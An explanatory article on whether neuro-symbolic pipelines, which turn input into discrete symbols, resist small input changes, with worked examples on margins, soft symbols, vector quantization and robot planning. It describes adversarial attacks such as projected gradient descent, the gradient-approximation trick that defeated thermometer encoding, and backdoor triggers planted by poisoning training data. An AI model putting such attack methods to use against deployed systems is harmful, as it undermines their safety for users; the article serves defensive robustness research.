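# Does reasoning over discrete symbols make AI systems robust to small input changes?

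## What are neuro-symbolic pipelines, and what counts as a small change in the input?

A neuro-symbolic pipeline is an AI system in which a neural network turns raw input into symbols and a program then works on those symbols. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes on examples. The raw input may be a photograph, a sound recording or a sentence. The symbols are discrete labels from a fixed list, such as object classes (Tomato), properties (isSliced) or actions (Slice). The program may be a line of arithmetic, a logic engine that applies if-then rules, or a planner, which searches for a sequence of actions leading from a symbolic start state to a symbolic goal. *Security of AI-Systems* (Müller, Vogt and colleagues, 2022), a study for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, describes the general pattern as a neural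 module that infers an intermediate abstraction from raw data and a symbolic module that deduces the final result from it.

Engineers build systems this way for several reasons. People can read the symbols and check the rules, and a network that only has to recognise digits needs no examples of addition if the program already contains the rule for it. Another reason is robustness, which means that a system keeps giving the right output when its input changes in ways that should make no difference. Shinoda, Takezawa and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Robustness to Variations of Objects and Instructions*, expected the symbols in their household robot simulation to be "robust to small changes in the input because of their discrete nature". The field has not settled whether they are. After a 2026 workshop at CNRS, the French national research organisation, Marra, Genevès and colleagues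 (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, wrote that researchers still need to test when symbolic structure improves robustness, and how far the benefit depends on the encoded knowledge being valid in the new setting.

### One instruction, step by step

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to "slice the red tomato carefully" while its camera shows a tomato and a knife on a counter.

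The image goes to an object detector, a neural network that finds and names the objects in a picture. The detector in Shinoda and colleagues' system is Mask R-CNN. For each object, it outputs a class and a mask, which is the set of pixels the object covers. For the kitchen scene, the classes would be Tomato, Knife and CounterTop. The class Tomato leaves out the tomato's size, its shine and the bruise on one side.

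The sentence goes to a language parser, which Shinoda and colleagues built by adding two classifiers on top of RoBERTa, a language model already trained on large amounts of text. One classifier picks the action from a list of eight, and the other picks the thing acted on from a list of 81. The parser turns the instruction into Slice(Tomato), where Slice is the predicate (a property, relation or action) and Tomato is its argument (the thing the predicate applies to). Neither list includes "red" or "carefully", which are modifiers, words that narrow or qualify an object or an action.

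Shinoda and colleagues left the choice of movements to a further neural network. A fuller pipeline has a planner at this point, as does the one that Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *DANLI*, built to follow written dialogue in simulated kitchens. Their agent gives every object a numbered name, such as Tomato_0, and places it on a three-dimensional map, and a separate network labels states such as dirty or switched on. These facts go to the planner in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which is the usual formal language for describing planning problems. A PDDL domain lists the types of object, the predicates, and the actions with their conditions and effects. A PDDL problem lists the objects present, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal. On the model of the sample that Zhang and colleagues print, the core of the tomato problem would look roughly like this:

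```
(:objects  Tomato_0 - Tomato   Knife_0 - Knife)
(:init     (isVisible Tomato_0) (isVisible Knife_0) (isNear Knife_0))
(:goal     (isSliced Tomato_0))
```

In the sample domain, the robot may pick up an object only if it is near that object and holds nothing else. If another rule says that slicing requires a knife in the hand and a tomato within reach, the planner returns PickUp(Knife_0), GoTo(Tomato_0), Slice(Tomato_0). Simpler software breaks GoTo into single turns and steps. Before slicing, the robot must also find Tomato_0 again in its current camera view. Researchers use "grounding" to mean the link between a symbol and what it stands for in the image, the text or the world.

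The planner receives only symbols, so if the detector outputs Apple instead of Tomato, the planner can't check the label against the image. In Zhang and colleagues' design, the robot would then search for a tomato that is already in front of it. Zhang and colleagues fixed their list of symbols in advance, and they warn that the agent will fail on a task with new objects or predicates until someone updates its knowledge and retrains its perception. In *PDDL-ART*, Kamale and Berenson (2026) have a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together, choose the symbols. It writes the PDDL domain and problem from one expert demonstration, a description of the task and a list of action names. On household and engine-maintenance tasks, their system succeeded 93.3% of the time on average, compared with 78.3% for a planner based on a vision-language model.

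### End-to-end models

An end-to-end model is a neural network trained to go from raw input to an answer or action with no explicit symbols in between. In robotics, the common form is the vision-language-action model. *VLAMotor* (2026) describes the monolithic version, in which a single model takes in camera images, the instruction and the robot's state and outputs executable actions. Given the tomato instruction, such a model would produce motor commands directly, and an engineer would find no labelled slot inside it holding the word Tomato. The words "red" and "carefully" would also be part of the input, but whether they influenced the movement would depend on training.

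*From Pixels to Actions* (2026) argues, in support of a model named NEO-VLA, that even ordinary end-to-end robots compress the image too early. According to the paper, handling objects often depends on local geometry, boundaries, depth and subtle changes of state, and these are the signals most at risk when a visual encoder condenses the image before any reasoning about action begins. Those encoders output long lists of numbers, which keep far more of the image than a bare class name does.

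Many systems lie between the extremes. The robot policy in *NS-VLA* (2026) parses the instruction into a sequence of symbolic steps. A neural controller then generates the movements for the current step using both the symbol and the camera images. Visual details that the symbol omits can therefore still affect the motion, so results about pure pipelines may not hold for such hybrids.

### Hard and soft symbols

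A detector's last layer usually assigns a probability to every class on its list, such as 0.90 to Tomato, 0.07 to Apple and 0.03 to all the others combined. A pipeline with hard symbols passes only the most probable class to the reasoning stage, while one with soft symbols passes on the whole probability distribution for the reasoning stage to calculate with. Marra and colleagues note that the link between network and logic often takes this probabilistic form.

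The standard illustration is the addition of two handwritten digits. A network looks at each image separately and gives a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. The probability of a particular sum is then the total over all the digit pairs that produce it:

P(sum = s) = total of P(first digit = a) × P(second digit = b), over all pairs with a + b = s

*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) works through an example of adding the digits in two images. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1, and the second image 0.2 and 0.6. Only the pairs 0 + 1 and 1 + 0 make 1, so the probability that the sum is 1 is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50. With hard symbols, the program would receive a 0 and a 1 and answer 1, with no indication that other sums had half the probability.

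DeepProbLog, their programming language, turns the question "is the sum 1?" into a formula of additions and multiplications like the one above. The formula also shows how much each of the network's outputs affects the answer. In this example, raising the first image's probability of being a 0 by 0.01 raises the probability that the sum is 1 by 0.006. The training procedure uses these sensitivities to adjust the network from examples labelled only with their sums. Scallop, a later language by Li, Huang and Naik (2023), works in a similar way but can save computation by keeping only the *k* most probable ways of reaching each answer. With *k* = 1, it would keep the pair 0 + 1, which has probability 0.48, and drop the other pair.

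Such a network learns without labels for the individual digits, so it can reach the right answers using symbols that do not mean what their names suggest. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) calls this failure a reasoning shortcut.

Switching between hard and soft symbols sometimes takes only one line of code. In Scallop, the fact 0.96::actor(2,3) means that a game character is in cell (2,3) with probability 0.96, and an operator named top can reduce a set of competing facts to the most likely one. Li and colleagues used such facts in a small maze game, where a network identified the contents of each cell and logical rules found a safe path. After 50 training games, the program reached the goal in 99.4% of tests, while an end-to-end network needed 50,000 games to reach 84.9%. The program needed far less training data, but the test mazes looked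 like the training mazes, so the experiment provides little evidence about robustness to disturbed input.

### Changes that should not matter

A perturbation is a change to the input that should not change the correct output, so whether a change qualifies depends on the task. Swapping a red tomato for a yellow one is a perturbation if the instruction is "slice the tomato", but not if the instruction is "slice the red tomato" and another red one lies beside it, because the system should then slice that one instead. Experiments on robustness have studied several kinds of change, which differ considerably in what "small" means.

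An adversarial perturbation is a small change designed to make the system fail. For images, researchers usually limit its size with an L-infinity budget. A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, here scaled from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), and the L-infinity distance between two pictures is the largest difference between numbers at the same position in the list. A budget of 0.03 means that no number may change by more than 0.03, about eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, which most people would hardly notice. But all the numbers may change at once, and a colour picture of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, so many small changes in well-chosen directions can add up to a large effect inside the network.

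Projected gradient descent is a common way to find those directions. The attacker's program calculates whether raising or lowering each number in the image would increase the model's error, then moves each number a little in that direction. If a number goes beyond the budget, the program pulls it back to the limit. It then repeats these steps. Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, ran 100 such steps against digit-reading models, with a budget of 0.03 and full access to the model, including its symbolic program. A robustness figure means very little without its budget. On photographs of leaves, the same budget of 0.03 defeated every model completely, so the team cut it to about 0.007 to see any difference between the models.

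Corruptions are perturbations that are not designed to fool the system, such as blur, noise, fog and changed lighting. Richards and colleagues used existing collections of corruptions, with 15 kinds for handwritten digits, including rotation and motion blur, and 19 kinds for small photographs, each at five strengths. Some of these change the pixel values far more than an adversarial perturbation does. For example, rotating a digit by a few degrees flips many pixels along its edge between black and white, though any reader still sees the same digit.

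Success against corruptions such as blur probably should not count as evidence that a system is safe from attackers. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026) reject that inference in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* because an adversary, unlike random noise, exploits a model's internal structure. Müller and colleagues saw reasons to assume that the two kinds of robustness go together, but added that a robustness test cannot replace a security check.

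Three other kinds of change are small only to a human. The first is in an object's appearance. The apples in ALFRED, the collection of simulated household tasks that Shinoda and colleagues used, vary in colour, shape and texture, and a different apple can alter every pixel in its part of the picture. The second is a paraphrase, such as "cut up the red tomato, and take care" for "slice the red tomato carefully". ALFRED has about three annotators' wordings for each task, which differ in their verbs, in how they refer to objects, and in whether they include modifiers. The third is an irrelevant added sentence, as in "The window faces the garden. Slice the red tomato carefully." The addition doubles the length of the input but should not change the plan. A numerical budget such as 0.03 can't describe these changes because they are small in meaning, which a person has to judge.

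A backdoor trigger works because an attacker has already tampered with the training data, adding the trigger to some inputs and giving those inputs false labels. The trained model behaves normally unless an input contains the trigger, in which case it produces the output the attacker wanted. Corallo and colleagues altered 10% of the training examples in most of their tests and tried four triggers. The first was a small patch at a fixed position, which is easy to see but covers few pixels. The second bent the whole image very slightly, and the third altered selected frequency components. Both of these changes extend across the image, but people find them hard to perceive. The fourth imitated a reflection in window glass, which a viewer may notice without suspecting anything.

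### Measuring robustness

The simplest measure is accuracy under attack, the share of all test inputs that the model still answers correctly when someone attacks them. Many studies report an attack success rate instead. Richards and colleagues define it as the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

attack success rate = (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) ÷ clean accuracy

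They apply the same formula to corruptions. A lower rate looks better, but it can mislead when the models start from different levels. Take two invented models:

| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 45% | 50% |
| Model B | 60% | 36% | 40% |

Model B has the lower attack success rate, but it answers fewer attacked inputs correctly because it answered fewer correctly before the attack. In the extreme case, a model that answers "Tomato" for every picture has an attack success rate of zero.

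Something similar happened when Richards and colleagues trained image classifiers on 5% of the usual data. The attack success rate was lower for the neuro-symbolic model than for the plain network (0.680 against 0.704), but the difference was well within the variation between training runs. The neuro-symbolic model was also less accurate on clean images (30.1% against 41.1%), so under attack it classified about 9.6% of all images correctly, compared with about 12.2% for the plain network. The lower attack success rate is therefore no reason to prefer the neuro-symbolic model.

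Corallo and colleagues use "attack success rate" for a different quantity. They include only inputs that the model answered correctly before the trigger was added. When the attacker wants a particular output, they count a success only if the model produces it. Suppose that out of 100 such inputs, the trigger changes 10 answers to the attacker's chosen one and 60 to other wrong answers. The attack success rate is then 10%, although the model now gets 70 of the 100 wrong. When the attacker wants any error, they count all 70.

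Household-robot studies usually report the share of tasks completed, separately for rooms that appeared in training and rooms that did not. To test sensitivity to wording, Shinoda and colleagues varied the annotator's phrasing while keeping the room and the required actions the same. They then sorted the tasks into those where the robot succeeded with every phrasing, with some, or with none. Tasks where it succeeded with only some phrasings show sensitivity to wording, since a robot that fails with every phrasing probably has some other problem, such as an object shut in a drawer.

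## Why might discrete symbols resist small changes?

The expectation that symbols resist small changes rests on rounding. A thermometer that displays whole degrees shows 21 whether the room is at 20.8 or 21.3, so a heating program that reads only the display acts the same in both cases. A neuro-symbolic pipeline with hard symbols works in a similar way. It applies three functions in turn:

output = R(Q(g(x)))

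The input x might be the part of the kitchen picture that shows the tomato. The network g gives every class a score, Q picks the class with the highest score, and R is the program that reasons with that symbol. Suppose g scores Tomato at 6, Apple at 4 and everything else lower. If someone dims the lamp, the scores may shift to 5.5 and 4.2. Q still picks Tomato, so R receives the same symbol and returns the same plan. All the inputs for which Q picks a given class make up that class's region, and a change that keeps the input inside its region has no effect on anything after Q.

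Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*, gave this argument a mathematical form. In networks whose parts send each other messages, they replaced each message with the nearest entry from a learned list, so that the receiving part gets the same message for every variant of "cat". Their theorems limit the gap between a system's average result on a sample of messages and its true average. For continuous messages, the limit includes an extra term that grows with how strongly the rest of the network reacts to a change in the message. That term disappears for discrete messages, which Liu and colleagues interpret as robustness to noise. But the theorems don't limit how often a disturbance will push a message from one entry to another.

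Digital electronics is the usual model for this kind of robustness. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026), a speculative account of why language models develop internal on-off switches, points out that rounding a signal to distinct levels makes it possible to detect errors that would otherwise build up unnoticed. This works in a computer chip because engineers set the voltages for 0 and 1 far apart compared with the noise. Pictures of tomatoes and pictures of apples have no such designed separation, so some may lie very close to the boundary between the two regions.

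A designer can widen the regions by using fewer symbols. Luu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization*, about software agents that round their observations before acting. With fewer symbols, more perturbations stay inside one region, but the symbols carry less information. For example, a kitchen detector with only the symbols Food and Tool would be hard to disturb, but it couldn't help a robot find the tomato. A small change can also still push an observation near a boundary into the neighbouring region.

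### How large a change is safe?

The distance to the boundary depends on two numbers. The margin m is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. L is the most that this gap can change per unit of change in the input. A perturbation of size d can therefore shrink the gap by at most L × d, and the symbol stays the same as long as something is left of the gap. That holds for every perturbation smaller than

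safe size = m ÷ L

In the tomato example, m is 2. If L is 50, with input changes measured by the L-infinity distance, no perturbation smaller than 2 ÷ 50 = 0.04 can change the symbol. For a less clear picture with a margin of 1, that threshold is 0.02. An attacker limited to changes of 8/255, about 0.031, cannot change the symbol for the clear picture but might for the less clear one. The threshold is only a guaranteed minimum, so the less clear picture may also keep its symbol.

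L must be the most that the gap can change per unit. If 50 is instead the most that any single score can change, one score could fall while its rival rises. The gap could then shrink by 100 per unit, and both safe sizes would halve. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) derives a version for Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In that version, L covers the whole list of scores, and the safe size is the margin divided by √2 × L.

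A large margin guarantees little if L is unknown. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on the same small photograph. An ordinary image classifier had a margin of 10.2, but a change to the photograph with a Euclidean length of about 0.07 was enough to erase it. A network designed to keep L at 1 was guaranteed to keep its label for changes up to about 0.24. A quick way to find an upper limit for an ordinary network's L is to multiply the limits of its layers. Ten layers that can each double a change give a limit of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, but limits found this way are typically far too high.

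The formula is harder to use for language. Brau and colleagues note that standard attention layers, the main component of transformer networks, have no finite L. The RoBERTa parser in Shinoda and colleagues' household robot is a transformer, so multiplying its layers' limits gives no guarantee.

A symbol that is guaranteed to stay the same may still be wrong. If the detector labels the tomato Apple by a wide margin, the same formula guarantees that the label will stay Apple under small changes to the input.

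### End-to-end classifiers also pick a discrete label

An end-to-end image classifier also outputs a discrete symbol, the class with the highest score, so it too has regions, boundaries and margins. Brau and colleagues state the margin formula for ordinary classifiers. Researchers first found adversarial perturbations in these same systems, so choosing from a discrete list can't be enough to stop them.

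Language models provide an even clearer counterexample. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next choice. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and Zhou (2026) ran the same model on the same prompt and hardware with two 16-bit number formats, which round slightly differently. The models always chose the highest-scoring token, yet across six models and three benchmarks, between 49% and 100% of prompts led to different outputs. Whether a token changed depended mainly on the gap between the top two scores, and one changed token often altered everything after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a similar effect on mathematics problems. Given the same prompts, more than 90% of one model's outputs differed between computing set-ups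 in a 16-bit format, compared with 2.2% in a more precise 32-bit format. Discrete tokens didn't prevent these changes because many of the choices between them were nearly tied.

The objection is weaker for a robot whose end-to-end model outputs continuous movements. There is no final rounding step, so a slightly different image can produce a slightly different arm movement. This is not necessarily worse than outputting a symbol, because a small error in a joint's angle may do no harm, while a switch from Tomato to Apple can send the robot to search the fridge.

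### What an intermediate symbol could add

If symbols do make a pipeline more robust than an end-to-end classifier, the advantage has to come from how they divide up the work.

Using discrete symbols may divide a task into easier ones with wider margins. To add five handwritten digits, an end-to-end network has to distinguish 46 possible sums, produced by 100,000 combinations of digits. In a pipeline, the network only has to distinguish ten digits, one image at a time. Choosing from a shorter list does seem to be easier. Shinoda and colleagues' parser picked the right action from a list of eight in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the task type and the room, but the right argument from a list of 81 in only 64% to 96%. They suggest that the length of the list may explain the difference. Still, an intermediate task can be harder than the original one. In one of Richards and colleagues' pipelines,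 the network had to recognise concepts such as "has wheels" before the program could identify an aeroplane, even though some photographs show planes with their wheels retracted.

A fixed program also removes the learned reasoning layers that an attacker could target. When an end-to-end network adds digits, its later layers have learned only an approximation of addition, so a perturbation too weak to make a 3 look like an 8 might still push them to the wrong sum. A program that receives 3 and 5 always returns 8, so an attacker has to change at least one of the symbols. Richards and colleagues came close to isolating this effect by replacing the learned reasoning layers with a program while keeping the same kind of image network. The resulting system resisted attack better on digit tasks, but not on leaves or spoken words. Corallo and colleagues dispute the common assumption that such systems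 are "robust-by-design", because the connection between network and logic may give attackers another part to attack.

Finally, symbols can constrain one another. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* (Wu and Yu, 2025) describes a simulated robot that stacks objects using predicates such as On and Clear. If block A is on block B, the top of B cannot be clear, so a scene description that includes both predicates must contain an error, which rules can sometimes catch. The addition task lacks this redundancy because every pair of digits has a valid sum, so a wrong digit breaks no rule.

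### Every extra symbol is another chance to fail

Dividing a task into more symbols makes it more likely that a disturbance will change at least one of them. If a plan needs n symbols and each independently has probability q of remaining unchanged, the probability that all of them remain unchanged is qⁿ. For six symbols with q = 0.95, this is 0.95⁶, or about 0.74.

Real failures are rarely independent. Fog over the whole picture, for example, may spoil several symbols at once. The plan would survive 95% of the time if all six symbols always failed together, and 70% of the time if no two ever did. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula on language models that answered ten linked questions about the quality of clinical trials. The formula used the accuracy on single questions to predict that three models would get all ten right in 2.17%,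 11.90% and 89.35% of cases, but the observed figures were 0.00%, 8.80% and 88.99%. Huang and colleagues attribute the differences to correlated errors. Unequal difficulty could also explain why all three results were lower than predicted, because a few hard questions reduce the product more than the average accuracy suggests.

In robotics, small error rates add up quickly. *SkillWrapper* (2025) reports that a single wrong predicate can make planning fail. Its vision-language model judged 86.7% of predicates correctly on one robot, which had 11 facts to track, and 98.5% on another, which had 13. If the errors were independent, the whole description would be right about 21% of the time on the first robot and 82% on the second.

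*ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using vision-language models for planning. In one, the model answered yes-or-no questions about predicates and a symbolic planner chose the actions. In the other, the model chose the actions directly. The symbolic method solved 46% of block-stacking tasks, compared with 9% for the direct method, but only 5% of simulated household tasks, compared with 34%. An episode could require up to 120 predicate judgements. Even at 99% accuracy, all 120 would be right only about 30% of the time, and for household predicates such as "open" and "reachable" the best models stayed below 90%. Compounding errors were probably not the only cause of the low household score, since the robot could see only part of each room. The system also rechecked its predicates during each episode, so it could recover from some errors. These errors occurred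 on unperturbed images, but errors caused by a perturbation would compound in the same way.

An attacker can target the symbol that is easiest to change. If a plan depends on four symbols that are certain to stay the same under perturbations smaller than 0.06, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.012 respectively, only perturbations smaller than 0.012 are certain to leave the plan unchanged. But changing a symbol matters only if the program's answer depends on it. Mistaking a 7 for a 1 changes the answer to an addition task by six, but has no effect on a count of how many digits are 3s or 4s.

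### What soft symbols give up and gain

A pipeline with soft symbols loses exact invariance because it skips the rounding step Q. In the earlier example of adding two handwritten digits, the sum was 1 with probability 0.50. Suppose a smudge on the first image lowers the probability of the digit 0 from 0.8 to 0.7 and raises that of the digit 6 by 0.1. The probability that the sum is 1 then falls to 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.44. With hard symbols, the program would still receive a 0 and a 1, so its output would stay the same.

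In return, soft symbols have no sudden jumps. If the probabilities of Tomato and Apple move from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, a hard symbol switches from Tomato to Apple, while each probability in the soft symbol changes by only 0.02. An exact probability calculation also limits how much the reasoning stage can magnify a disturbance, because an answer's probability cannot change by more than the total probability moved within the separate symbols. In the smudged example, a shift of 0.1 changed the answer's probability by 0.06. Learned reasoning layers have no such limit unless their designers build one in.

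A planner can also use the uncertainty to decide what to do next. When confidence in a relation is too low, Wu and Yu's robot takes a closer look or pushes an obstacle aside before it commits to a plan. These extra steps raised its success rate by 4.7% to 10.0%, depending on the task. By contrast, *SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, 2026) defines a state in which every fact has a probability, but its planner sets each probability to 0 or 1, and the paper leaves handling uncertainty to future work.

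Soft symbols help only if the network is unsure when it is wrong. An attacker who pushes the probability of Apple to 0.99 gets nearly the same result from a soft pipeline as from a hard one. The attacker can also use the sensitivities that make soft pipelines trainable, which show how each pixel affects the final answer through all the symbols at once. Richards and colleagues found that attack success hardly changed when they kept fewer combinations of symbols at test time than in training, although they had suspected that keeping unlikely combinations might give an attack more to amplify.

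## Does turning inputs into discrete codes stop attacks by itself?

A neuro-symbolic pipeline combines rounding with named symbols and a fixed program, so its robustness could come from any of the three. Some neural networks use only the rounding. They replace parts of the input with codes from a fixed list and pass the codes to another neural network, with no rules or planner. If discrete codes were enough to stop attacks, these networks should resist them too.

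### How vector quantization works

Vector quantization is a common way to produce such codes. A neural network called an encoder turns an image into a series of vectors (lists of numbers). The quantizer has a codebook, a numbered list of vectors of the same length, learned in training. It replaces each encoder vector with the number of the closest codebook entry, measured by Euclidean distance. The next network uses that number to look up the entry and never receives the original vector.

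In a two-dimensional example, a codebook has entry 1 at (1, 0), entry 2 at (0, 1) and entry 3 at (1, 1). If the encoder outputs (0.9, 0.2), its distances to the three entries are about 0.22, 1.20 and 0.81, so the quantizer outputs 1. A perturbation that moves the vector to (0.8, 0.4) doesn't change the code, because entry 1 is still the nearest. At (0.8, 0.6), entry 3 is nearer than entry 1 (0.45 against 0.63), so the code changes to 3.

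Real codebooks are much larger. TiTok, an image tokenizer (a network that turns images into codes), represents a 256-by-256-pixel image with 128 codes. Its codebook has 8,192 entries of 64 numbers each. Unlike the symbol Tomato, a code such as 4,071 has no agreed meaning, so the next network has to learn how to use it.

As in the margin argument, safety also depends on how far the vector moves when someone alters the picture. The encoder, not the quantizer, determines that distance.

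### Thermometer encoding and hidden gradients

Early defences rounded the pixels directly, without an encoder. Thermometer encoding replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, every value between 0.6 and 0.7 becomes 1111110000. Buckman et al. (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, reported that accuracy under the strongest attack then known rose from 50.00% to 79.16% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their best networks also used adversarial training, which means learning from attacked images as well as clean ones.

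The gain came largely from a weakness in the attack. Projected gradient descent follows the gradient, which measures how the model's error changes with each pixel. With thermometer encoding, changing a pixel from 0.66 to 0.661 doesn't change the code, so the gradient for that pixel is zero and the attack has no direction to follow, even if a change of 0.05 would fool the model.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, got round this with an attack that runs the real model, steps included, to get its answer, but calculates the slopes as if each step were a gradual rise. The slopes are slightly wrong, but over many repetitions they lead to images that fool the model. With pixel changes limited to 0.031, an earlier attack had left a thermometer-encoded network at 50% accuracy, and the new one reduced it to 0%. For the network that also had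 adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%. Adversarial training without thermometer encoding kept about 47%, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues attributed this to training against only the weaker attack.

In the original results, images designed to fool a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack, with full access to the model, reduced it only to 80%. This was a warning sign. An attacker with full access could have used the first set of images, so the direct attack must have been failing for some reason other than the model's robustness. Athalye and colleagues listed five such signs, which other researchers began to use as a test. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) use defences that add random noise to argue that a defence can pass this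 test and still have hidden gradients.

### Inputs with wide gaps between them

Rounding protects a network when the inputs already fall into well-separated groups. In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) rounded pixels to different numbers of levels and attacked the results with the ramp method. On handwritten digits, an ordinary network had 0% accuracy under an attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3. Rounding every pixel to black or white and retraining the network raised this to 80.9%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. Most pixels in these images are close to 0 (black) or 1 (white), and the rounding boundary is at 0.5, so a black pixel raised by 0.3 still rounds to black.

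Photographs have pixels at every brightness, and many lie close to a rounding boundary. On CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 2/255, an ordinary network kept 4.2% accuracy under attack. Rounding brightness to eight levels and retraining raised this to 28.1%. Using two levels raised it to 46.4% but cut clean accuracy from 95.0% to 80.4%. These gains are not trivial, but the budget was a quarter of the 8/255 at which attacks defeated thermometer encoding. At 8/255, Chen and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks, and rounding added less than two percentage points to their 45.5% accuracy under attack. Choosing the levels to suit the photographs did not help much more.

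Typos are easier to defend against than pixel changes because a designer can list them in advance. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) let an attacker make one typo in every word of a sentence. They sorted common words into clusters and replaced each word with its cluster's code before BERT, a language model, read the sentence. For example, "aut" could be a typo for "at" or "aunt". If both words share a code, "aut" can have that code too, so the typo doesn't change BERT's input, but BERT can no longer tell "at" from "aunt".

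Jones and colleagues made this trade-off explicit with a score for each way of clustering the words:

score = γ × fidelity + (1 − γ) × stability

Stability is high when a word's typos map to few codes, and fidelity is high when common words keep codes of their own. The designer balances the two by choosing γ, a number from 0 to 1. At γ = 0, all words that share a typo must share a code, which can merge whole chains of words. "At" and "about" have no typo in common, but each shares one with "abet", so all three get the same code. A higher γ can separate "at" from "about", but the typos of the rare word "abet" may then map to more than one code.

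Across six language tasks, BERT with these codes had an average accuracy of 71.3% against every combination of typos the attacker was allowed. BERT with a spelling corrector averaged 35.3% against a simple search for harmful typos. Each sentence had so few possible encodings that Jones and colleagues could check them all, so hidden gradients can't explain the 71.3%. But the guarantee depends on knowing the perturbations beforehand, and it does not cover synonyms or two typos in one word.

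### Agents that round their observations

Luu and colleagues used a separate codebook of 8 or 16 values for each measurement their software agents received, such as the angle of a joint. They scored robustness as an agent's average reward over a range of attack budgets, scaled to a maximum of 100. Across five simulated control tasks, such as walking and hopping, the codebooks raised the average score by about 11 points. On the walking task, the score rose from 55.7 to 68.4 with codebooks and to 60.4 with rounding to evenly spaced values.

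The tests also included two Atari games, with only four levels per pixel. In Freeway, an attack with a budget of 3/255 reduced an ordinary agent's reward from 33.9 to 0, while the agent with codebooks still earned 32.9. In Pong, an attack with a budget of 10/255 reduced the reward of the agent with codebooks to −20.3, close to the minimum of −21.

The attacks were fairly weak. One was random noise, and the others used ten steps of projected gradient descent, whereas Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000. Luu and colleagues cite earlier work in which the most powerful attackers learned their strategy through trial and error, but they did not test their agents against such an attacker, and they do not describe an attack adapted to the quantizer. They count it as an advantage that nobody can calculate slopes through the rounding step, but the same property made thermometer encoding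 look safer than it was. Some of the benefit may still be real, because Atari screens consist mostly of a few flat colours, so their pixels may be separated much like those of handwritten digits.

### Sketches, paintings and other natural shifts

Discrete codes have a better record on unusual images that nobody designed to fool the model. Mao, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness*, worked with vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. They gave each patch a code from a codebook of 1,024 entries. Some of their models received only the codes, while others received the codes and a short description of the pixels. All of them trained on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and then faced seven sets of different images. For the largest model, the results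 were as follows (percentage correct, except in the last row):

| Test images | Pixels only | Codes only | Codes and pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 78.7 | 78.7 | 79.5 |
| Art and cartoons | 38.2 | 48.8 | 44.8 |
| Sketches | 28.6 | 39.1 | 34.6 |
| Photographs repainted in the style of paintings | 10.4 | 22.2 | 19.4 |
| Objects in odd positions and settings | 28.7 | 30.3 | 30.6 |
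| Newly collected photographs | 67.3 | 66.5 | 68.1 |
| Unaltered photographs that fool classifiers | 16.9 | 14.8 | 17.2 |
| Corruption error (lower is better) | 53.5 | 55.2 | 46.2 |

With codes alone, the model improved most on images that keep an object's shape but change its texture. It did slightly worse on the new photographs, the deceptive photographs and the corruptions. Adding the pixels back removed these losses in this model, but not in every model. After training on a larger collection, a model with both inputs correctly classified 45.0% of the deceptive photographs, compared with 46.6% for pixels alone and 36.6% for codes alone. The objects in those photographs are often small, and Mao and colleagues found that the codes tend to lose small objects, text, human faces and parallel lines.

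These gains probably arise because the codes discard texture, which forces the network to rely on shape. The margin argument does not explain them, because a sketch of a dog has very different pixel values from a photograph of one. When an image had the shape of one object and the texture of another, the ordinary transformer's answer matched the shape in 42% of the cases where it named either object correctly. The figure was 62% with codes added, and it is 96% for people. When Mao and colleagues replaced the codes with continuous features from a network of the same design as their encoder, the gains disappeared, so the coarseness of the codes seems to matter, not just the extra network. They did not test any deliberate attacks.

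### Attacks on image tokenizers

Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, supplied those tests for newer systems. Their attacker may change every pixel by up to 2/255 or 4/255 after the system has finished training. They used two main attacks:

- The tokenizer attack needs access only to the encoder. It searches for the perturbation that moves the encoder's vectors as far as possible from their original positions, without using the codebook, the correct answer or the rest of the system.
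- The end-to-end attack has access to the whole system and the correct answer, and tries to make the final output wrong. To calculate slopes, it treats the quantizer as if it passed the vectors through unchanged, a simple version of the ramp method.

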